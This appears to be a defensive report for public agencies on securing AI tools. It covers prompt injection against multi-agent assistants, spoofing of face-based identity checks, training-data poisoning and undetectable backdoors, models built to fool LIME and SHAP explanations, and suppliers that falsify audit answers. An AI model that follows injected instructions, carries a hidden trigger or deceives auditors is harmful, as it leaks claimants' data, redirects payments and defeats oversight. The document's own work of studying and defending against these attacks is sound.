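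In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) examined systems in which several AI assistants pass work to each other. In one experiment, they used CaMeL to protect three assistants separately: a coordinator, one that searched a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database and asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague. The coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging assistant, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging assistant sent the summary to the colleague but also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

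The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between assistants through separate channels. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 tests for each model and design.

| Model | No separation | CaMeL in each assistant | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
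| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The protection made the assistants less useful. On 112 tasks from a separate test about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to decide every step before anything read the documents. In the tribunal example, if the letter said the date was in an attachment, the assistant could open the attachment only if the program already allowed for it.

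Separation made GPT-5.5 less useful without any measurable gain in security, because no attack succeeded even without it. An agency that used a recent model without separation would still be taking a risk, because the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested. Separation does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so it should work better against newly worded attacks.

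The 0.0% rate measured in 949 tests is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4% for attacks of the same kind. The software that tracks untrusted values can also miss some indirect influences and wrongly label a value as trusted.

*INFUSE* (2026) found much less benefit. It tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, which restricts the tools an assistant may use, on five models that worked through a computer's command line. Neither control measurably reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers had adapted both controls themselves and limited their conclusions to those versions. A command line can run almost any program, so limiting the assistant's tools may have done little to limit what it could do. An agency should ask a supplier for test results from the product it is buying, because products based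 on the same design may perform differently.

Some newer designs try to preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one component explores the untrusted content and passes only short hints to a second component that acts. Developers can trade usefulness against security by adjusting how much information the hints contain, but the design offers no formal guarantee. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data by trust and confidentiality. It hides a result from the planning model only if exposing it would restrict what the assistant may do next.

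### Official advice in 2026

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act without continuous human intervention. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents, including abolishing repetitive tasks that have little value.

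The agencies recommend that organisations that do use agents grant only the access each task needs and assign separate roles to components that read and components that act. A person must approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. Agents should not be able to alter their own logs. The agencies also advise giving agents little autonomy at first and extending it gradually.

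In one hypothetical case, a procurement agent has access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every act appears under the agent's trusted identity.

Taken literally, the advice rules out agents that work on benefit claims or sealed court files, because both are sensitive. A tool that only summarises a file for a clerk is not an agent in this sense, although it becomes one if the office lets it send letters by itself. The guidance is not binding, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its main points in August.

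The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that supports state and local governments, accepts somewhat more risk. Its *Prompt Injections* (March 2026) concludes that these attacks are likely a growing threat to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, because those governments widely use generative AI, which is susceptible to injection, and attackers intend to target it.

In *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), the Center for Internet Security recommends limiting AI tools to the minimum access they need, keeping inventories of what each tool can reach, training staff and including AI in security tests. It would allow AI tools to run code or make high-impact changes if a person approves first. The joint guidance also requires approval, but would keep agents away from sensitive work altogether. The stricter position seems safer for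 a benefits office, because approval works only if staff have time to review what they approve.

The CIS announcement refers to real-world examples of attackers using prompt injection, but Help Net Security describes several of them as proofs of concept. In one case that went further, a released update to Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025 contained an instruction to delete files and cloud data, and Amazon issued a patch two days later. The CIS report is better evidence of what prompt injection can do than of how often it happens to governments.

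### A benefits-office assistant before and after

A hypothetical benefits office has 40,000 claim files and an AI assistant that can search all of them, read the shared mailbox and browse the web. The assistant can also send email, change the bank account that receives a payment and use information from earlier conversations. Its answers can contain links, images and web page code.

After a review, the office cuts these permissions. The assistant can read only the claim that a caseworker has opened. It has no web access or memory, and its answers appear as plain text. It can draft letters and propose changes, but a caseworker must approve each one on a screen that ordinary software produces.

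A claimant now files a medical report with a hidden instruction, and the model follows it.

| What the instruction attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leak other people's claims | Can expose any of the 40,000 files | Fails, because the assistant cannot open them |
| Leak this claim's file | Can email it to anyone | Works only through a letter that a caseworker approves |
| Redirect a payment | Can change the bank account at once | Works only if a caseworker approves the new account |
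| Show a fake login page | Can display one in an answer | Fails, because the code appears as text |
| Affect later sessions | Can plant text in the assistant's memory | Can act again only when someone reopens the same claim |
| Slant the summary | Can omit the claimant's earnings | Can still omit them |

These limits make the assistant less convenient. If a caseworker approves 15 letters and changes a day at two minutes each, the approvals take half an hour. Staff also can't ask the assistant to find claims that share a bank account, a common sign of organised fraud, but an ordinary database search can find them without a language model reading any documents.

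Even an assistant that can read only one claim may reveal information the claimant should not see. The file may contain an investigator's notes or the new address of a former partner who fled violence. An injected instruction could make the assistant include that address in a routine letter to the claimant, and a hurried caseworker might approve it. The office can prevent this by keeping such details out of any session that drafts letters.

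None of these cuts prevents a slanted summary, because the assistant needs no special permission to leave something out.

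## Defending identity checks that use faces

An impostor can control almost everything an agency receives in an online face check, because the selfie and often the identity photograph come from the claimant's own phone.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, requires face-based identity checks for its more sensitive online services, and the company ID.me carries them out. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), people used those services more than 150 million times between 2021 and 2024.

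### How a remote check works

Suppliers differ in the details, but a typical check has five steps.

1. The person photographs an identity document, such as a driving licence, and takes a selfie or a short video.
2. Software examines the document for signs of forgery.
3. The system runs a liveness check on the selfie or video.
4. A face-matching model turns the selfie and a reference photograph into two lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are.
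5. The system accepts the person if the similarity score reaches a threshold.

On an invented similarity scale from 0 to 1, two pictures of the same woman taken years apart might score 0.86, while a picture of her and one of her sister might score 0.71. A threshold of 0.80 would accept the first pair and reject the second. The agency or its supplier chooses the threshold, and a "match" means only that the score reached it.

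The source of the reference photograph matters as much as the threshold. Some systems use a photograph the government already holds. Others use the one on the document the person has just uploaded, and a match then shows only that the same face appears in both pictures, not that the name on the document is that person's.

### False faces, false video and blended photographs

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a false face, such as a printed photograph, an image on a screen or a silicone mask. The camera records a physical object, so software can look for the texture of paper, the glare of a screen or the edge of a mask.

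In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds false video to the system, which processes it as if the camera had just recorded it. The video contains no paper or mask to detect, so the agency also needs evidence that the video came from a real camera on a phone that nobody has tampered with.

Morphing blends two people's faces into one photograph for a document. If the result resembles both people closely enough, either can pass a comparison with it. A liveness check does not help, because each person shows their own living face. The issuing authority can prevent most morphing by taking the photograph itself instead of accepting one from the applicant.

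### The Shanghai tax invoices

Two people surnamed Wu and Zhou used fake videos to pass the face check on a government tax platform in China, according to Shanghai prosecutors cited in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The pair bought personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. A specially prepared phone sent these videos to the platform instead of footage from its camera. Their shell company could then issue fake tax invoices to clients.

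The pair had operated since 2018, and prosecutors put the face value of the invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, describes about the same amount as money the pair collected. The prosecutors' version is more likely to be right, and if it is, the pair's income and the lost tax could both have been much smaller. Neither account explains how the authorities discovered the fraud.

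### The California unemployment claims

ID.me's face comparison was accurate in the California fraud but didn't help, because the error lay in accepting forged driving licences. The New Jersey man with the wigs used licences that combined stolen personal details with his own photograph, so the licence photograph and the selfie showed the same living man. MITRE ATLAS reports that he wore the same wig in both. Comparing his selfie with his victims' real licence photographs would probably have exposed him.

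He filed at least 180 claims between October 2020 and December 2021, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California (*New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*). The claims sought more than $7.5 million, and the government lost at least $3.4 million. His sentence also covered a separate fraud involving pandemic loans.

An internal investigation at ID.me identified the man, and the company referred him to federal law enforcement. The blog Frank on Fraud describes several claims he filed on one day under different names while wearing the same wig. Cameras at cash machines also filmed him near his home in New Jersey, although he was claiming to live in California.

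Investigators needed time to find the full extent of the fraud. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reported early allegations of 78 claims and about $900,000 in losses. By sentencing in May 2023, the claims had more than doubled and the losses had almost quadrupled, so an agency should treat its first count of such a fraud as a minimum.

### The gov.br accounts

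Brazilians use gov.br accounts to log in to federal services. On 13 May 2025, the federal police launched Operation Face Off against a group that had taken over other people's accounts by imitating their faces. The blog Brownpipe reports five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants.

*O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025) puts the number of accounts at about 3,000 and lists deepfakes, simulated video and hyper-realistic masks among the methods. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) reports that artificial blinks, smiles and head turns defeated the liveness check. The group took money owed to the real beneficiaries and obtained payroll loans through Meu INSS, the social security app. These sources are press and opinion pieces rather than court findings, and they do not give the total loss or explain how the police found the group.

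Exploiting weaknesses in liveness checks, which Souza Júnior calls unprecedented, may have been new in Brazil, but the Shanghai pair had started using a similar method seven years earlier.

Later tests suggest that asking people to move is still a weak defence. *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (InsiderPH, December 2025) reports a new MITRE ATLAS case in which testers used face-swapped video to pass mobile identity checks of the kind banks use. According to SecurityBrief US, modern deepfake tools can reproduce the movements such checks ask for. The testers worked for iProov, which sells identity verification, so the case shows the attack is possible but not how often criminals use it.

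### What the tests measure

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of two different people that the software accepts as a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it rejects. Testers usually measure false matches with pairs of people who made no effort to look alike, so a low false match rate is little evidence that the software will reject masks or deepfakes.

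Liveness checks have their own two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attackers. Suppliers should always quote both, because a check that rejected everyone would have an APCER of zero.

NIST published its first test of liveness software in 2023. Ngan, Grother and Hom, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, measured how well algorithms detected several kinds of false face in ordinary two-dimensional images. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* counts 82 algorithms and concludes that the best catch most attempts. Combining several algorithms improved the results.

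Performance depended heavily on the type of attack. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that one company's algorithm had an APCER near zero for printed photographs and screen replays. Silicone masks were harder to detect, and in that test only three algorithms wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users. Biometric Update considers any higher rate unworkable in a live service. An agency that asks only for an average across all attacks could therefore buy a product that stops photographs but lets masks through.

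The NIST tests were also limited to passive algorithms, which analyse an image without asking the person to move, and to attacks using objects in front of a camera. A good result is therefore not evidence of protection against injected video like that used in Shanghai. InsiderPH points to a European standard, CEN 18099, which sets out tests for injection attacks. iProov urges buyers to prefer suppliers tested against it. The advice is self-interested but sensible, because the two kinds of test measure protection against different attacks.

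### How repeated attempts add up

A small chance of success becomes a large one if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance of success per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
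|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Making a system ten times as accurate brings almost no benefit if the attacker can make ten times as many attempts. An agency that allows 100 attempts could reduce the risk far more easily by allowing three.

Limiting attempts per account is not enough. Suppose a gang has 3,000 stolen identities and makes three attempts with each, at a 1% chance per attempt. It can expect to open about 89 accounts without ever exceeding the limit. To stop this, the agency also has to count attempts by device, internet connection, bank account and postal address. The California fraudster had his benefit cards sent to addresses he controlled, so counting claims per address might have exposed him sooner. Families and hostel residents also share addresses, so a high count should lead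 to a manual check, not an automatic refusal.

The agency could also count claims by face, comparing each new selfie with those from earlier claims. This might have caught one man who reused the same wig. But with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a million stored faces, each honest claimant would match about ten strangers. It would be more practical to compare only claims that already share something else, such as an address or a device.

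The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts rarely are. If a liveness check reliably detects a certain mask, showing it the same mask 100 times won't help the attacker. But an attacker who finds a method that works can probably reuse it on the next identity with much more than a 1% chance of success. The agency should therefore review the attempts just before a confirmed fraud, which may show the attacker practising.

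### Stricter thresholds and rejected claimants

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also more honest people. In an invented example, 100,000 honest claimants apply for a benefit, along with 1,000 impostors who use their own faces.

| Setting | False match rate | Impostors accepted | False non-match rate | Honest claimants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 1% | 10 | 1% | 1,000 |
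| Stricter | 0.1% | 1 | 4% | 4,000 |

The stricter setting stops nine more impostors and rejects 3,000 more honest claimants. If staff can resolve each rejection in a 20-minute appointment, the extra work takes 1,000 hours. If a rejected claimant has to wait a month for money to pay the rent, the harm is much greater.

A stricter face-match threshold would probably not have prevented any of the three frauds. In California the two pictures showed the same man, and in Shanghai and Brazil the attackers presented the victims' likenesses, which can score as high as the victims themselves. An agency worried about these attacks should fund document checks, liveness checks and limits on attempts before tightening the face match.

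Few agencies seem to know how many honest people their checks turn away. In 2022, the IRS commissioner testified that ID.me authenticated about 70% of users, compared with about 40% under the previous system. The other 30% could include fraudsters, people who gave up, and honest people the system rejected.

Another figure that ID.me supplies, the "true pass rate", excludes people who abandon the process and people the company considers highly likely to be fraudulent. An honest person whom the system wrongly flags as a fraudster therefore does not count as a failure. If 1,000 people start a check, 200 give up, the system flags 100 as fraudsters, 70 fail and 630 pass, the true pass rate is 90%, although only 63% of those who started passed.

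Rejected claimants need another way to prove who they are. Since February 2022, IRS users have been able to verify their identity in a video call with an ID.me agent, without providing a selfie. This helps people whose selfies fail, but a face-swapped video might also fool the agent. An office appointment is harder to attack because an impostor has to appear in front of staff and security cameras, and cannot make many attempts in a short time.

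Office visits are difficult for people who live far away, have a disability or cannot take time off work, so an agency should offer video calls as well. Attackers will look for the easiest route, so staff need to examine documents with the same care on every route. GAO also reports that ID.me added support for residents of Puerto Rico and for people in the Mississippi Delta without adequate broadband. An agency should therefore break down its rejection figures by region, as well as by age, sex and skin tone.

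### What to disclose about a supplier's tests

GAO found that the IRS could not show any measurable goals of its own for identity checks and relied on ID.me to assess its own performance. The IRS also had not listed ID.me's AI in its AI inventory by March 2025, and an official who worked with the company did not know that the agency's AI oversight rules might apply. The IRS agreed to correct these problems.

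Under its contract, the IRS pays for ID.me's service only when users pass. The reseller that supplies the service argues that this encourages good performance. But the supplier also earns as much from an undetected impostor as from an honest taxpayer, so the agency has good reason to measure wrongful acceptances itself.

Government agencies can also withhold bad news about the services they run. In March 2023, the inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA) confirmed that Login.gov, the GSA's shared login service, did not meet the federal standard for this level of identity check. The GSA had known this and misled the agencies that used the service by not telling them. Login.gov obtained its certification in October 2024.

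At a minimum, an agency should publish the name of the product, who tested it and when, and the error rates at the threshold the agency uses. It should report attack acceptance rates separately for photographs, masks and injected video, and the number of attempts behind each rate. If a laboratory made 150 attempts and none succeeded, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

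The agency can reasonably withhold which mask or video passed the test, and which signals trigger a fraud alert, because those details would help someone prepare an attack. The overall rates are much less useful to an attacker, because they mainly indicate how many attempts an attack might need, and limits on attempts should already make that number impractical.

### When the agency can say only that the face matched

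Suppose a pensioner notices that repayments for a loan she never requested are coming out of her benefit. She complains, and the agency replies that her face matched. The match cannot show whether her loan was fraudulent, because every loan approved through the system passed the face check, including the fraudulent ones.

A high score would not prove that the pensioner took the selfie either. If the threshold was 0.80 and the selfie scored 0.97, a stranger probably did not use his own face, but he could have used a video made from the pensioner's photograph, which could score just as high. Fraudulent parties do pass these checks, and ID.me sends the IRS an hourly report of those who have.

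Other records can help her much more. In this invented case, they might show that the phone used for the loan had never logged in to her account before, that someone used it to open 14 other accounts in the same week, and that the money went to a bank account opened the previous day. If the agency recorded only "match", she would have to prove that she had not sat in front of a camera on a particular evening months ago.

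The IRS requires ID.me to delete biometric data within 24 to 48 hours after a user passes or abandons a check, and recordings of video calls within 30 days. Deletion protects users if someone breaks into ID.me's systems, but it also destroys the best evidence of fraud, because an undetected impostor counts as a user who passed. An agency that deletes images this quickly should keep the score, the liveness result and the device details for at least as long as a victim can dispute a transaction.

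The pensioner may also find it hard to get her account back. If the impostor registered his own selfie under her name, as in the California fraud, later checks against it would reject her and accept him. She would then need an official who can examine her documents in person, replace the selfie and stop the repayments while the agency investigates.

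## Testing models and data that come from suppliers

An agency that buys a model inherits the results of everything its supplier did to build it. The Internal Revenue Service let ID.me assess its own performance, and other agencies will be tempted to let their suppliers do so too, because checking a model properly takes data, time and skilled staff. But a supplier may have something to hide, or may have unknowingly passed on a compromised component.

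### How a model can arrive compromised

Suppose a benefits office buys an assistant that answers caseworkers' questions. A large developer trained the underlying language model on text from the web. The supplier trained it further on 50,000 sample questions and answers, some written by contractors, and connected it to a searchable collection of regulations and tribunal decisions. An attacker could interfere at any of these stages.

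| Where the attacker interferes | What the attacker needs | When it takes effect | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to publish or submit text that the developer or supplier will use | After training, often only when a trigger appears | Retrain the model on clean data |
| Training process or finished model | Access inside the developer or supplier | When someone presents the trigger | Replace the model |
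| Search collection | A way to add or alter a document | As soon as a search finds the document | Remove the document |

The search collection is the easiest of these to attack and to repair. A forged tribunal decision in the collection could state a rule that favours certain claimants. The assistant would quote and cite it correctly, so a caseworker who checked the citation against the collection would find nothing wrong.

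CNJ advises courts to check the quality, origin and integrity of such collections, check that they are up to date, and guard against poisoned documents. The office could compare each document with the official source, record who added it, and store a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. These steps are impractical for the text used to train the underlying model, because that text may run to hundreds of billions of words.

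### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the training data. If so, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers carried out the study jointly.

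The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Larger models received proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, which made 72 models.

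Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred word fragments chosen at random. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

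The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A second set of experiments adapted an existing model, which is closer to what most suppliers do. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model anyone can download, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. The poisoned model also performed about as well as a clean one on standard tests, so a buyer who checked only its general ability would have missed the backdoor.

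The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which would be a nuisance in a benefits office but which staff would notice at once. Teaching a model to favour particular claims may take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test this, or whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally carry out before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The largest model tested was also small by today's standards.

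An agency should therefore not treat 250 poisoned examples as a safe limit, or as a number proven to make an attack work. The more useful finding is that clean data does little to weaken the effect of poisoned data. If a supplier promises that 99.9% of its 500,000 training examples are sound, the other 0.1% is still 500 examples.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Besides poisoning data, an attacker inside the supplier can plant backdoors in a model that no efficient test will detect, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount. It could then sell approvals to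 applicants.

A test is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Trying every possible key would eventually expose the backdoor, but with a large enough key it would take longer than anyone could wait. The proofs also depend on cryptographic assumptions that experts widely believe but have not proved.

The researchers built two main kinds of backdoor. One works with any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The supplier adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a buyer who can only send inputs and read answers has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. A buyer who can examine the model's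 internal structure may find the component, because the researchers did not try to disguise it.

The other kind is undetectable even if the buyer can inspect every parameter and all the training data, but the researchers proved this only for two simple types of model, each with a single hidden layer between input and output. Both types contain numbers that an honest supplier would draw at random.

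In one of them, the dishonest supplier draws numbers that look random but follow a regular pattern along one secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every feature the model calculates from it, which reverses the answer. To tell these numbers from random ones, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions). Some modern encryption depends on the same problems being hard. The backdoor's one weakness is that anyone who sees both an original input and its altered version can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

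### What the theorem means for a purchase

Goldwasser and colleagues did not find such a backdoor in any commercial product, and their strongest result does not cover the large language models that courts and agencies buy. Real attackers may well use cruder backdoors that tests can find, and an agency that stopped testing because of the theorem would miss them.

The theorem rules out any promise, based on tests alone, that every model a laboratory passes is free of backdoors. An agency that asks bidders for a "no backdoors" certificate should read it as a record of the tests someone ran. The agency also needs some reason to trust the people who trained the model, or a way to limit the damage a backdoor could do.

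One remedy Goldwasser and colleagues examined is for the supplier to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The buyer would have to provide the random numbers used in training or have them verified, because tampering with them is enough to plant a backdoor. This approach would suit an agency that rents computing power to run a procedure it chose, but it is much harder to apply when the agency is also paying for the supplier's expertise.

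Further training after delivery can fail, although it seems simpler. The researchers showed how to build a model that this kind of training does not change at all. A third remedy is to run each input several times with different small random changes, called noise, and average the answers. This works if the attacker's alteration is smaller than the added noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger alteration, and too much noise spoils the answers to honest applications.

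A benefits office could apply the same idea more simply by rounding claimed amounts to the nearest ten pounds before scoring them. This would remove a signal hidden in the pennies but not one hidden in the spelling of an address. The office could also compare the score with one from a different supplier's model and send large disagreements to a caseworker. The two models will not have the same backdoor unless their suppliers share a component or a dishonest employee.

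### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

Later work suggests that attackers who can only poison data are in a weaker position than attackers inside the supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. An attacker can plant one only if the model learns from the attacker's examples which inputs contain the trigger. If the model can learn this rule, a defender with as many examples can learn it too by repeating the training. The attacker can't use this method to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard to learn from examples.

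Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this reasoning. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together. Neither did better than chance when the trigger depended on a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

The result is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that a model has one. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and a buyer with no reason for suspicion has no such examples. The result would be more useful after an incident. Investigators who had kept a few hundred suspicious claims might be able to work out the rule that linked them, whereas blocking each known trigger would leave the attacker free to invent new ones. The result offers no protection against a supplier who tampers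 with the parameters directly or with the random numbers used in training.

### What 300 clean tests show

If an agency runs 300 randomly chosen recent claims through a model and finds no mistakes, it can say with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below about 1%. This is because, if the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of tests is a quick way to get the 1% figure.

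| Random tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

A perfect score in 300 tests is therefore compatible with 10,000 failures in a million cases. If the agency finds one failure in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and it would need roughly 470 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back to 1%.

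These figures hold only if the agency draws the cases at random from the kind of work the model will do and someone can recognise a failure. It is easy to spot an invented date of birth but hard to notice that a summary omits an argument. The model must also stay the same. If the supplier replaces it in March, a figure measured in January no longer applies, even if the product keeps its name.

Above all, the limit does not apply to cases that an attacker chooses, because the person who planted a backdoor can put the details that trigger it into every claim they submit. Random tests could easily miss it. For example, a backdoor might respond to a combination of details found in one of every ten million honest claims. The chance that 300 random tests include such a claim is 0.003%, and even with a million tests it is only about 10%.

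### When the explanation is false

Agencies often ask suppliers to make their models explainable. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each fact about a person contributed to a result. They submit many altered versions of the person's record to the model and see how the result changes, without examining the model's interior.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that defeat both methods. They used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The researchers tested their own deliberately racist model, not COMPAS itself. Their model rated defendants as high risk if they were African American and as low risk otherwise.

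They then hid the racism in three steps.

1. They created altered records in the same way as LIME or SHAP. LIME adds random amounts to the facts, so a defendant with two previous convictions might become one with 2.7.
2. They trained a second model to tell these artificial records from real ones, which was easy because many of the artificial records look like nobody in the real data.
3. They joined the parts together. Real defendants received the racist rating, while artificial records received a rating based on a harmless decoy, an invented fact unrelated to race.

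The explanation methods therefore analysed behaviour that no real defendant would encounter. The table shows the results for defendants whose data the researchers held back for testing.

| Result on the COMPAS data | Version built to fool LIME | Version built to fool SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One decoy displaced race as the most important reason | 100% of cases | 84% of cases |
| Same rating as the openly racist model | 100% of cases | 91% of cases |

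With two decoys, the attack on SHAP moved race out of first place in the ranking of features in only 67% of cases. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an agency gains some protection by using more than one method and not announcing which ones. This protection is limited because the models built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied the LIME and SHAP values together. The combined score still identified the bias in conditions where SHAP alone had started to fail, and it deteriorated more gradually than LIME. But the paper tested it only against attacks designed for one method or the other, and a dishonest supplier could design an attack for the combination.

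A more direct defence is to test for the disguise itself. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) compared the model's answers to artificial records with its answers to the most similar real cases. A disguised model often answers similar records differently, which an undisguised model should not do. Their method detected the deception and restored the hidden facts to the explanations. The auditor needs to collect real cases independently of the supplier, which is easy for an agency with its own archive.

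*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews a proof that a biased model can be made to look fair, even when everyone can see its predictions, if auditors rely on explanations produced afterwards and do not inspect the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that auditors have several ways to detect such deception but cannot eliminate it in general.

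LIME and SHAP remain useful to an honest developer looking for mistakes, but they are poor evidence that a supplier is honest. In the COMPAS experiment, counting the model's ratings of real defendants by race would have exposed its racial bias at once.

### Suppliers that recognise a test

Counting results works only if the supplier gives auditors the same answers as everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public ad library. According to the report, Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements regulators would have found, but did not screen all its advertising in the same way.

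A supplier can pass a fairness test by falsifying only a few answers. The minimum number is the amount by which the gap between two groups' approval rates exceeds the test's limit, multiplied by the number of cases in the smaller group and rounded up. If an auditor submits 400 cases, half from each group, and the gap is one percentage point too wide, the supplier needs to change only two answers. If one group has only 50 cases, changing one answer is enough, so auditors should include similar numbers of cases from each group.

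Auditors can catch this by including cases for which they already know the model's true answer, perhaps from submitting them earlier through the ordinary service. But with 20 such cases among the 400, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one of the supplier's two changes affects one of them.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the supplier which cases the auditor will use. The supplier must answer a much larger set and commit to its answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of them without revealing which ones. Suppose the supplier answers 4,000 cases and the auditor uses 400. The supplier now has to change about 20 answers for an average of two to fall among the 400, and more to be confident of passing. The method requires no changes to the model, but the supplier has to take part, so the contract must require its participation.

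An agency can avoid some of this trouble by running the model on its own computers, where the supplier's staff cannot see or alter individual answers. But a model like the one built on the COMPAS data still recognises artificial records without its makers' help, so the test cases must also look like ordinary work.

The agency should also choose the test cases itself. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) discusses how someone can select a sample that makes a biased system look fair and still closely resembles the full data. A fairness report based on the supplier's selection is therefore weak evidence, even if every figure in it is correct.

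### Testing as an attacker would

Random tests measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, while adversarial tests are meant to find the worst failure that a determined person can cause. An agency needs both because each misses different kinds of failure.

| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of recent cases | Common mistakes | Rare inputs and backdoors |
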